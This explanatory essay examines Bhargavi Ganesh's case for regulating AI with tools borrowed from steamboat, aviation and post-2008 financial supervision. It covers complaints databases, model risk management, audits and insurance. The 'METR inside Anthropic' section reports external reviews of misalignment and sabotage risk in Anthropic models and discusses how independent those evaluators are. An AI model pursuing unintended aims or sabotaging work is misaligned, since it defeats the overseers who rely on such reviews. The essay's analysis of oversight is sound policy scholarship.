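# Bhargavi Ganesh on what financial regulation teaches AI governance

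## Ganesh's work and her argument from regulatory history

Bhargavi Ganesh is a postdoctoral researcher at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. She works on AI governance, the study of how laws, public authorities and organisations steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Her main argument is that governments can regulate AI by adapting the licences, inspections, accident records and complaint systems they built for earlier technologies and crises, rather than starting from nothing. One of her precedents is financial regulation after the 2008 crash.

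After an economics degree at New York University, Ganesh began her career at non-profit research organisations and government institutions, where, according to Purdue University's *Bhargavi Ganesh*, she used statistics to measure how consumer finance policies affected marginalised groups. An early profile, the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Bhargavi Ganesh*, also lists research on housing policy and on the problems that automated decisions in the financial sector cause for consumer protection. She took a master's degree in computing and public policy at Chicago before her doctorate in informatics at the University of Edinburgh, which her *About Me* dates to 2021–2026.

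Ganesh's doctoral project, *Who's Responsible Anyway*, compared how well government regulation and the rules that organisations and professions make for themselves assign responsibility for what AI systems do. Her supervisors were Stuart Anderson, of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. During the doctorate she spent six months as an intern at the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (since renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit). She worked in its AI assurance team, which deals with checking whether AI systems perform as their makers claim. She also advised the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards agency, according to *Dr. Bhargavi Ganesh, PhD*, a profile from the credit counselling organisation Money Management International. She is now at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, where one affiliated professor applies models of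 financial regulation to AI safety and a co-lead helped to set up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### What she has written on finance

Ganesh's output is modest. Her fullest text is *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, a policy report of about forty pages. She wrote it during a fellowship with BRAID, a British programme that brings the arts and humanities into work on responsible AI. The UK's culture department commissioned the report, and she presented the findings to the department in April 2023, according to her *Talks & Presentations*. The report was not published until July 2024, and it describes the situation in March 2023. Its coverage of finance consists of one row of the main table, a sentence on who contributed to the 2008 crisis, two warnings about audits and insurance, and some references to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, mainly to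 its public database of complaints.

A 2023 chapter by Vallor and Ganesh in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Responsibility* uses consumer finance as a historical example, alongside steamboat engineering and environmental governance, according to the abstract in Ganesh's *Publications*. The twelve-page chapter is mainly philosophical and treats responsibility as a practice of care towards people who are vulnerable to one's power. Ganesh also has a 2023 abstract in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. It is about evaluating new AI governance measures in general, and its title does not mention finance. The latest paper on her list, from 2025, uses interviews with 22 practitioners to study how hospital radiology departments govern AI.

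Ganesh makes a general argument from regulatory history, with finance as one case. She has not published a theory of financial regulation for AI, so the lessons from finance are only as sound as the general argument.

### Five cases and one set of questions

Two ideas from the ethics of technology frame the problem. A *responsibility gap* occurs when society bears a harmful outcome without holding anyone responsible for it. Ganesh credits the term to Andreas Matthias, who coined it in 2004 for the actions of machines that learn. *Many hands* is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people and organisations contribute to an outcome. With an AI system, these may include the people who labelled the data, the firm that trained the model, another firm that adapted it and the official who acted on its output. Each may have too little knowledge or control to answer for the result.

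To find out how governments dealt with such problems before, Ganesh compares several historical cases from Britain. She uses structured, focused comparison, a political science method in which the researcher asks the same questions about each case to learn under what circumstances something happens. Her overall question is how governance emerges in response to innovations. For each case, she asks what law resulted, what it was meant to achieve, what opponents said, what part government played in collecting information and in testing, and which legal tools it used.

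| Case | Law | Intended outcome | Objections at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Steam Navigation Acts, 1846 and 1851 | Fewer accidents | Accidents were isolated; employers might take less care once an official body took charge |
| Civil aviation | Air navigation rules, 1919 | Public confidence in flying | Threat to the development of civil aircraft |
| Medicines | Acts of 1941 and 1968 | Limits on advertising and on false claims of benefit | Newspapers would lose advertising |
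| Air pollution | Clean Air Act, 1956 | Less smoke and smog | An act of 1936 already sufficed; smokeless fuel might run short |
| Financial crises | Financial Services Act, 2012 | A new framework for supervising banks and financial services | Cost, less lending, banks leaving London |

Ganesh points out that none of the governments got its rules right at the first attempt, and Britain rewrote its drug laws many times over a century. Governments also had to act while people still disagreed about the facts. When early boilers burst, engineers, operators and pilots gave different explanations, the wreck often destroyed the evidence, and newspapers printed sensational stories. Registers, compulsory accident reports and official investigations gradually showed whether a disaster was a one-off or part of a pattern. In each case somebody also had to decide who was responsible for what, such as how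 far a pilot was liable for a crash, or how to divide the blame for a harmful medicine between the seller and the person who administered it. For 2008 she names banks, insurers and rating agencies, along with the complexity of the financial products and the failure of the models meant to predict risk.

In 2022 Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor won a best paper award at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics, for *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It*, a study of how the US government responded to steamboat accidents. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, the paper presents regulation as trial and error that must change along with the technology, and finds support in the steamboat era for independent government auditors and licensing. Britain followed the American example in passing a comprehensive law, and the United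 States adopted engineering standards and penalties for inspectors from Britain and France. In a later talk, Design Informatics' *BRAID x IDI Hybrid Seminar*, Ganesh called the steamboat a previously "ungovernable" technology and described governance as a form of innovation.

The 2024 comparison carries over part of that earlier work, basing its questions on a scheme that the historian Peter Maust devised to classify American responses to steamboat accidents (collecting information, testing inventions, legal penalties, comprehensive regulation). Ganesh applies these steamboat-based questions to aircraft and banks, so some of the similarity she finds between them comes from the questions.

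### The argument, and how far it holds

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. New technologies have produced responsibility gaps before.
2. Governments narrowed those gaps with imperfect rules, which they went on revising.
3. Most of the problems that AI poses resemble the earlier ones.
4. So the novelty of AI is no reason to delay regulating it.

Ganesh points out that AI researchers disagree about what the systems can do, why they fail and how serious the failures are, much as the boiler engineers did, and that the press exaggerates both benefits and dangers. Three things about AI do strike her as new. Open-source development lets anyone adapt a published model and makes it hard to trace where a harm began. The range of possible uses is so large that it is hard to define the illegitimate ones. And decisions are so individual that a person harmed by one may never learn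 that others suffered the same. But she thinks that combinations of existing tools, with some new measures, can be used to address these too, and that people have long excused delay by calling a challenge unprecedented.

The weak point is the claim that the rules narrowed the gaps, because all five cases are ones where governments regulated. The table includes no technology that a government left alone, none that courts and private insurers brought under control by themselves, and none where the law did more harm than good. Without such cases, the comparison can show how governments regulate and with what tools, but it can't show when they regulate or that regulation worked better than the alternative.

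The table also has a column for the intended outcome but none for what happened afterwards. The finance row even gives the intervention itself, a new regulatory framework, as the intended outcome. Finance also differs from the other four cases because banks already had a supervisor before 2008. Parliament then replaced it with three new bodies, so this is a case of a government repairing its own failed oversight. Ganesh does assert in the text that early efforts were building blocks for safer technologies. That may well be true of flying or medicines, but the comparison does not establish it.

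The history of American steamboat regulation provides an independent test of the claim about steamboats, with mixed results. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, traces three federal laws. Congress passed the first in 1838, after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. The law required inspections but let local judges who knew little about steamboats choose the inspectors, and it required "suitable" lifeboats without defining the term. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress took 33 days to pass a stricter law, with pressure tests for boilers, a list of permitted boiler materials and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement stayed local. In 1865 the *Sultana*, grossly overloaded and with a badly patched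 boiler that violated the 1852 rules, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service with the power to make rules, license officers and investigate accidents until 1871.

This is the iteration Ganesh describes, but it took 33 years to get from the first law to a working authority, and the early mistakes did great harm. The note draws a more demanding lesson than hers, that regulation should be specific and centralise enforcement early. But its evidence for improvement is thin. It calls the 1852 law undoubtedly helpful without giving accident rates, and it cites a compilation published in 1846 for accidents after 1852.

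*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* also includes a kind of case missing from Ganesh's table, in which regulation did threaten innovation. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the "Red Flag Act", limited road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of each one. Carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for the restrictions. Parliament had in mind traction engines of up to fourteen tons, but the same limits still applied a generation later to motor cars of about one ton. Ganesh's table shows opponents of the steamboat and aviation rules warning of threats to innovation, and the Red Flag Act is a reason for regulators not to dismiss such warnings as a reflex.

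The James Madison Institute (2026), a think tank in Florida, draws the opposite lesson from the history of steamboats. It says that with both steamboats and railroads, deployment came first, then measurement, then governance, and it recommends keeping to that order with AI. It concedes that people were harmed along the way. The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether the delay in governance was justified. Settling that would require estimating the harm that earlier rules would have prevented and the losses they would have caused.

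The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) raises a different objection, to a Californian report on advanced AI models. The reviewer calls it anachronistic to use present knowledge to assume that people at the time could have foreseen and prevented what followed. This objection is weaker against Ganesh than against advocates of regulation in advance, because she says that the first regulators learned by keeping records and changing the rules, not that they saw what was coming. It does count against confidently matching today's AI problems with old ones, because nobody yet knows which of today's problems will matter.

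Ganesh's argument still supports the narrower conclusion that newness alone is not a sufficient reason to wait, provided that governments have sometimes usefully regulated technologies that were new and poorly understood at the time. A few good examples are enough to show this. She also holds that registration, licensing, inspection and the other inherited tools "remain robust mechanisms" for AI, but that stronger claim needs evidence of each tool's results.

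She acknowledges some of the risks in her approach. Relying on precedent can make governments less inventive. It can also limit them to harms that earlier rules covered, leaving out those that nobody studied properly at the time, such as harms in marginalised communities. And it can repeat old policy failures, which is why she includes warnings about audits and insurance. The limit to familiar harms seems the most serious risk to her argument, since comparing AI with known cases will tend to reveal only the kinds of problems those cases involved.

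### What has dated since March 2023

Ganesh discussed the EU's AI Act when it was still a draft. She objected that its risk categories were somewhat arbitrary and that it overlooked decision subjects, the people an AI system helps to make decisions about, who may never use the system themselves. The Act has since become law as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* cites. Her criticisms apply to the draft and need checking against the final text. In 2026, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to delay several major deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the Wharton Accountable AI Lab. Governments do revise their rules, as Ganesh says, but they can loosen them as well as tighten them.

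She also thought human-level AI unlikely within three to five years (March 2026 to March 2028), and complained that talk of superintelligent machines drew too much attention. That judgement looks much less safe now, because AI has advanced very quickly since GPT-4, the newest system she considered, and more than a year remains before March 2028.

The premise of resemblance depends to a degree on these dates, though the historical premises do not. Ganesh based her list of what is new about AI on the systems of early 2023, and all three items concern how people distribute, use and contest AI rather than what the systems might be able to do on their own.

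## Financial supervision after 2008 as a model for AI regulators

Before the 2008 crash, Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms answered to one main regulator, the Financial Services Authority. Parliament abolished it through the Financial Services Act 2012, the law in the finance row of Ganesh's table, and three bodies now share the work of supervision. Supervision means continuing oversight of firms by a public authority that can license, inspect, investigate and restrict them.

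| Body | What it looks after | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Policy Committee (FPC) | The stability of the whole financial system (*macroprudential regulation*) | Monitors systemic risks; gives directions and recommendations to the prudential regulator |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | The soundness of individual banks, insurers and major investment firms (*microprudential regulation*) | Licenses and supervises those firms |
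| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | How firms treat customers and behave in markets (*conduct regulation*) | Licenses other firms; investigates business practices; publicises deception; bans products |

Suppose a bank sells mortgages on misleading terms to people who can't afford them. The FCA would ask whether the bank had deceived its customers, and the PRA would ask whether the bank could absorb the losses if those customers stopped paying. The FPC would ask how many other banks were making the same loans, because a fall in house prices would hit them all at once. Ganesh singles out the FCA's power to ban a product, regardless of which body licensed the seller, because it lets the regulator act early.

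Ganesh's summary is broadly right, but she loosely calls the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) "new regulators". *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, places the FPC and the PRA inside the Bank of England. The FPC is the Bank's committee for monitoring the whole financial system. The FCA is separate, and it covers competition and market integrity as well as the consumer protection Ganesh mentions. This arrangement matters to anyone who wants to copy it because the FPC can give orders to the PRA, which supervises firms.

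The banking industry, which Ganesh describes as very influential, warned of higher costs, less lending, the loss of banks from London and a competitive disadvantage for Britain. Critics also disliked the complexity of having three regulators. The competitiveness argument has since had some success, as the PRA and FCA now have a secondary objective to support economic growth. Davies and Smakman think such objectives can compromise safety without bringing much public benefit, and advise against giving them to AI regulators.

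### What Ganesh proposes for AI

Ganesh would leave much of the regulation of AI to the bodies that already oversee each sector, and add one body to record harmful events involving AI in any sector. The new body would aim to reveal systemic risk, the risk that failures spread or recur across a whole system. A medical regulator may hear about errors in hospitals and a labour regulator about errors in hiring, without either knowing that the same underlying model caused both. She suggests modelling the new body on two existing voluntary efforts, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository.

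This proposal draws more on steamboats and aircraft, where governments kept records of accidents, than on banks. The finance row's entry on collecting information covers only the abolished Financial Services Authority, which had a duty to promote public understanding of the financial system. It does not explain how the new regulators find out what firms are doing. Ganesh's incident body would also be weaker than the FPC. She wants it to have legal authority to do its job but does not suggest that it should direct other regulators. If it found the same fault in six sectors, it would have to persuade six regulators to act. The old complaint about three regulators would apply more strongly here, and the proposal lacks the Bank of England's answer to it, a clear chain of command.

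Second, she proposes that sector regulators should consider prohibiting illegitimate uses of AI. She means systems based on pseudoscience, such as software that is supposed to measure workers' productivity by watching them, and systems used to justify violating fundamental rights. She cites bans on medicines with very dangerous side effects as a precedent, though the FCA's product bans would serve as well. She warns that a ban should not favour some kinds of firm in the AI supply chain over others.

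Uses of AI are harder to ban than products, as Ganesh's example from medicine shows. A radiologist may use a system to decide which scans to read first, or to check scans already read. The same software poses different risks in each case, so approving it does not establish that a given use is safe. A regulator would have to know what users do with it. Ganesh therefore says that regulators may need new legal powers to intervene in fraudulent business practices, and enough money to hire people who can inspect proprietary systems and data.

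Britain adopted only part of this design. Davies and Smakman wrote in October 2024 that the government had asked existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI and had created a central function to monitor risks. It had given the regulators no new statutory powers and only limited extra resources.

### How individual decisions hide a shared fault

Ganesh's third proposal, a system for handling complaints, does draw on finance. People harmed by individualised AI decisions may not know of one another, so they struggle to form the group that a strong legal case or political campaign usually needs. Ganesh wants governments to tell people when an AI system has helped make a decision about them, explain the basis for it, and let them report harm. A central authority would pool the reports, publicise them and look for larger risks. One of her models is the complaints database of the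 US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

An invented example shows why pooling could help. Suppose 200 lenders use the same credit-scoring model, which misreads the records of people who have moved house twice in a year. Each lender wrongly rejects four such people a year, making 800 in all. If each of them has a one in four chance of complaining, the lenders receive about 200 complaints in total, or one each on average. Nearly a third of the lenders receive none, and only about ten receive three or more. Almost every lender therefore sees either no sign of the fault or what looks like a one-off mistake. An authority with all 200 complaints has a much better chance of seeing a pattern.

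The authority would still need to know which model was involved. If complaints identify only the lender and the type of loan, it will see a few complaints spread across 200 companies and could miss that they all involve the same model, which the applicants have probably never heard of. A complaints system for AI would therefore need to do more than copy the CFPB's database. It would need lenders to report which model they used for each disputed decision. Telling people the basis of a decision, as Ganesh proposes, would also help, because more complaints would then mention the double move.

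She also wants the central authority to issue "appropriate remedies", which is a different job from finding patterns. The CFPB passes complaints to companies for a response and does not verify them. Davies and Smakman suggest an ombudsman, an independent official who settles individual disputes. British finance already has one, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Ganesh leaves out of her table. An ombudsman can compensate one rejected applicant without discovering the other 799, so both functions are necessary.

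### Finance's own rules for models

Ganesh names failed risk-prediction models as one cause of the crisis, but she does not set out the rules that banks now follow for their models. Finance's own response is *model risk management*, the practices by which banks document, validate and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued joint guidance on it in April 2011. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its own principles for British banks in 2023, covering the classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage when a model performs badly.

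A bank lists its models and works out how much depends on each. Experts with enough independence to object then examine the theory, assumptions and data behind a model, normally before the bank first uses it. Afterwards the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank would consider adjusting or rebuilding it. Banks are also supposed to validate models they buy, even when the seller keeps the code and training data secret. Ganesh wants regulators to be able to do something similar with proprietary AI, although here the bank does the checking as the buyer.

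On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends these practices, mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, announced that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. That request was still planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), which also found that countries' approaches were increasingly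 diverging.

The regulators with perhaps the longest experience of overseeing models have given novelty as a reason to wait, reasoning that Ganesh rejects. Their guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI, including many of the systems that decide who gets a loan.

Even for those systems, validation by each bank would probably miss the fault in the invented example. The agencies advise banks to look for *aggregate* risk, which arises when several models share data, assumptions or methods, but each bank looks only at its own models. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not help much either, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay and the lender therefore has no outcome to compare with the prediction. Complaints can reveal this kind of error, which a bank's own checks tend to overlook. This is a good argument for Ganesh's proposal, though she does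 not make it herself.

### Risks that nobody complains about

Complaints and incident reports also miss some risks, because they arrive after someone has noticed a harm. Before 2008, the main danger was that banks and funds were building up connected risks that no supervisor could see. Borrowers who were still making their payments had little reason to complain.

In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, Paech and Cohen put this problem first. They wrote the working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to examine what governments can learn about digital markets from the financial sector. It draws on eighteen case studies of the crisis and of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). Philipp Paech, a professor of financial law, gives the main example in a blog post with almost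 the same title. Before 2008, regulators could see almost nothing of a "shadow banking" sector of some $60 trillion that did the work of banks. He concludes that governments must use reporting duties and disclosure standards to make such activity visible in advance.

Paech sees a similar build-up of risk in AI. A few companies supply the chips, cloud computing and models that everyone else depends on, so trouble at one of them would spread. Financial firms that rely on the same models and data also tend to buy and sell at the same time, which makes booms and crashes worse. Many of the suppliers are outside financial regulators' authority. An incident body might record such a failure well, but only after it had happened.

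Ganesh lists proactive monitoring of systemic risk among the tools governments have used, but her proposals for AI rely mainly on reports of harm. These proposals suit risks that recur, such as the same wrongful rejection at 200 lenders, but to address risks that spread, a regulator would need to know in advance who depends on which model. Davies and Smakman suggest developing something like the stress tests in banking, in which a regulator works out how banks would cope with a severe shock. For AI, a regulator might examine what hospitals or lenders would do if a widely used model failed for a week.

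The two later studies support Ganesh's general approach. Davies and Smakman use case studies by specialists to compare finance with medicines and carbon emissions, and they too conclude that AI regulators need independence, legal powers and enough money. They say that governments can set up such regulators before the evidence is complete and improve them later. This agreement is not fully independent, because the Ada Lovelace Institute is a partner in the programme that funded Ganesh's fellowship. It also does not fill the main gap in her argument, because all three sectors they compare are regulated.

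Paech also gives a reason for caution about the analogy. After 2008, financial supervisors could agree on one goal, stability, but governments want different things from digital regulation on privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants an FPC for AI, with power over other regulators, since its members would first have to agree on what they were protecting. It is less of a problem for a body that only records incidents, because people who disagree about privacy can still agree to count wrongful rejections.

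Ganesh's last lesson is that effective supervision is expensive. Where the reforms after 2008 worked, it was because governments paid for new data systems, skilled supervisors and permanent arrangements for cooperation. Ganesh expects digital regulation to cost at least as much.

### The CFPB since 2025

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Ganesh chose as a model for handling complaints, has since lost much of its capacity. Congress created the CFPB after the 2008 financial crisis and gave it many of the consumer protection powers that seven federal agencies had shared, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

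In February 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB's acting directors ordered its staff to stop work. Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the agency's inspector general, reports that the CFPB sent a termination notice to the contractor for its complaints database, and that no complaints reached the companies concerned from 11 to 27 February. The employees responsible did not discover the problem until 3 March because they were under orders not to work. In April the agency began dismissing about 87 per cent of its workforce, but a federal court stopped it.

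Even so, the CFPB lost 679 people, almost 40 per cent of its workforce, through retirements and voluntary departures between January 2025 and July 2026, GAO found in a second report in December 2026. The agency closed 83 per cent of the examinations it had under way and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It has started one new enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. The CFPB says it wanted to reduce the regulatory burden and respect the legal limits on its authority. Its proposal to cut its workforce by 67 per cent is still before the courts.

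Over the same period, the number of complaints more than doubled, from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The agency changed its complaints portal in response, citing abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. If the agency is right, part of the rise does not reflect how lenders behave. A public complaints system for AI would be open to the same kind of abuse, and chatbots make complaints very easy to write.

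In August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, along with its charts of the data. It argued that the accounts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that they misled consumers and harmed companies' reputations. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the agency who helped design the database, replied in Protect Borrowers' *Trump CFPB buries financial companies' abuses* that the complaints and accounts were the earliest warning system available.

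Such complaints can serve as an early warning even though, as the CFPB rightly says, they can't measure how common a problem is. They only need to be good enough to help investigators decide where to look, and people's own accounts may reveal an unexpected common cause. In the invented example, only those accounts would mention the double house move. The agency will still collect complaints and share them with other authorities, so some investigators can keep looking for patterns, but journalists, researchers and the people affected will find it much harder.

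Ganesh stresses that a complaints authority needs adequate legal powers. The CFPB had them, and they have not changed, although Congress has cut its funding, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization, funding cuts and litigation* (2026). The complaints system resumed after its interruption and the courts blocked the mass dismissals, so most of what the law required has survived. It was easier to drop work that the law allowed but did not require. Publishing people's accounts was optional, and the Act that created the CFPB sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. An AI regulator on this model would therefore need duties as well as powers, including duties to publish what it collects and to carry out a minimum programme of inspections.

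The agency's decline illustrates a drawback of centralisation. Congress had combined powers from seven agencies in one, so a single change of leadership could weaken oversight across the whole field. One case cannot show how often this happens to regulators, but a single national body for AI incidents would face the same danger. That is a reason to keep the voluntary incident databases running alongside it, with their own copies of the records.

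## Audits and insurance: financial failures to avoid repeating

Ganesh supports audits and inspections of AI and accepts that insurance might also help govern it, but she warns about both. She says audits must be completely independent to avoid problems such as *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Her examples are Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX. Insurance can bring *moral hazard* (taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss) and *adverse selection* (where the better informed side, often the riskier one, gains from what the other side cannot see). Her example is the 2008 crisis. She gives each warning one sentence and cites other works for the explanation.

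### Enron and Boeing

Enron, a Texas energy trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a partner who refused to sign would have put both at risk. Andersen's staff could see much of what Enron was doing. When one of the firm's own accounting experts objected, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

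At Boeing, the problem was more that the regulator lacked information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. For the 737 MAX, Boeing wrote software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the software. False sensor readings activated it on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

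Ganesh mentions both cases under capture, but the faults were different. Andersen, a private firm, had a conflict of interest. It knew enough to object but had a financial reason not to. The FAA had delegated so much of its work that it could no longer tell what it was approving. It was also partly captured in the ordinary sense, since congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Congress adopted different remedies for the two failures.

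| Question | Enron | Boeing 737 MAX | What Congress changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the checker? | Enron, for audits and consulting | Boeing, as employer | Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit (2002) |
| Who appointed the checker? | Enron's board | Boeing | Independent directors hire the auditor (2002); the FAA approves the manufacturer's choices (2020) |
| What could the checker see? | Much of the accounting | Boeing's staff saw the design; the FAA relied on what they passed on | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about such systems (2020) |
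| Who checked the checker? | Other accounting firms | A small FAA office | A public board inspects audit firms (2002) |

Companies still pay their own auditors, so the 2002 reforms reduced the conflict of interest without ending it. Under a stricter rule, a public authority would choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry.

Ganesh's demand for complete independence fits Enron well. It would have helped less with the 737 MAX, because an independent inspector who received only Boeing's summaries would have missed the same software. The FAA needed better access and enough engineers to use it. Ganesh asks for this elsewhere, saying that regulators need staff who can inspect proprietary systems. AI oversight risks repeating Enron when developers hire evaluators who hope for repeat business, and Boeing when regulators accept developers' own test results.

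### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried several forms of outside review at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In October 2026 it assessed Anthropic's argument that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

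For this review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in a company's argument but may never learn what the company left out. The FAA had much the same problem. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but an auditor is not completely independent if the company it audits can block publication.

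METR's access has varied between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other materials. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions, though it can still redact non-public information.

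In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

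Deeper access therefore lets evaluators learn more, but outsiders have to take more of their conclusions on trust. Financial audits work the same way. Shareholders never see the ledgers, so they rely on laws about the auditor's independence and on the public board that inspects audit firms. AI evaluators don't seem to have a counterpart to that board yet.

A month before the new arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside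 banks.

The worry about social ties is reasonable, but METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In its original review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor gets its powers from the law and can order a bank to change what it does. Anthropic chose METR, whose main power is to publish its findings.

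Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard covers conflicts like Andersen's, which came from fees. But Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude into other companies. A harsh finding could hurt Accenture's own business. This conflict is much closer to the one at Enron than anything Gyges describes at METR.

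### How insurance changes the incentive

Ganesh fears that insurance could create moral hazard, where a firm takes more risk because its insurer covers the losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can earn 10 million from releasing a product that has a 5 per cent chance of causing a 300 million loss. The expected loss is 15 million, so a firm that has to pay for the harm itself would lose 5 million on average by releasing the product, and has good reason to hold back. If the firm instead has a policy that covers such losses for a fixed 4 million a year, whatever it releases, it pays the 4 million either way. The release then adds 10 million to its profits, so the firm goes ahead and the insurer takes on the expected loss of 15 million.

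The insurer can restore the deterrent by basing the premium on the firm's conduct. If the release adds 15 million to the premium, the firm is again 5 million worse off for going ahead. This pricing can also reward precautions. Suppose spending 3 million on testing and monitoring would cut the chance of the loss to 1 per cent. The expected loss would fall to 3 million, and if the insurer charged that amount for the release, the firm would make 4 million after paying for the precautions and the premium.

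For this to work, the insurer must see whether the firm did the testing, how much the testing reduces the risk, and whether monitoring continues after the release. An insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge them the same. With equal numbers of each, the average expected loss is 9 million. At that premium, a careful firm, which has also spent 3 million on precautions, loses 2 million, while a careless one still gains 1 million. The careful firms do better without insurance, so they drop out. This adverse selection leaves the insurer with customers who cost it 15 million each and pay 9 million.

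### What the mortgage insurers did

Both studies Ganesh cites are about American mortgage insurance, which pays the lender when a borrower defaults. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, and Congress requires this insurance on the loans they buy that have small deposits. *Eyes Wide Shut?*, by Bhutta and Keys, explains that the requirement was supposed to provide a private check on the risks the two companies took.

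In principle, mortgage insurers had good reason to be careful, because they bore losses before the lenders they insured. Kahn and Kay (2020) point out in *The Impact of Credit Risk Mispricing on Mortgage Lending* that this reverses the usual insurance arrangement, in which the customer bears the first part of a loss. If a buyer borrowed 95 per cent of the price, the standard policy covered 30 per cent of the loan. The buyer's deposit absorbed the first losses and the insurer the next, so the lender lost nothing until the house had fallen in value by about a third.

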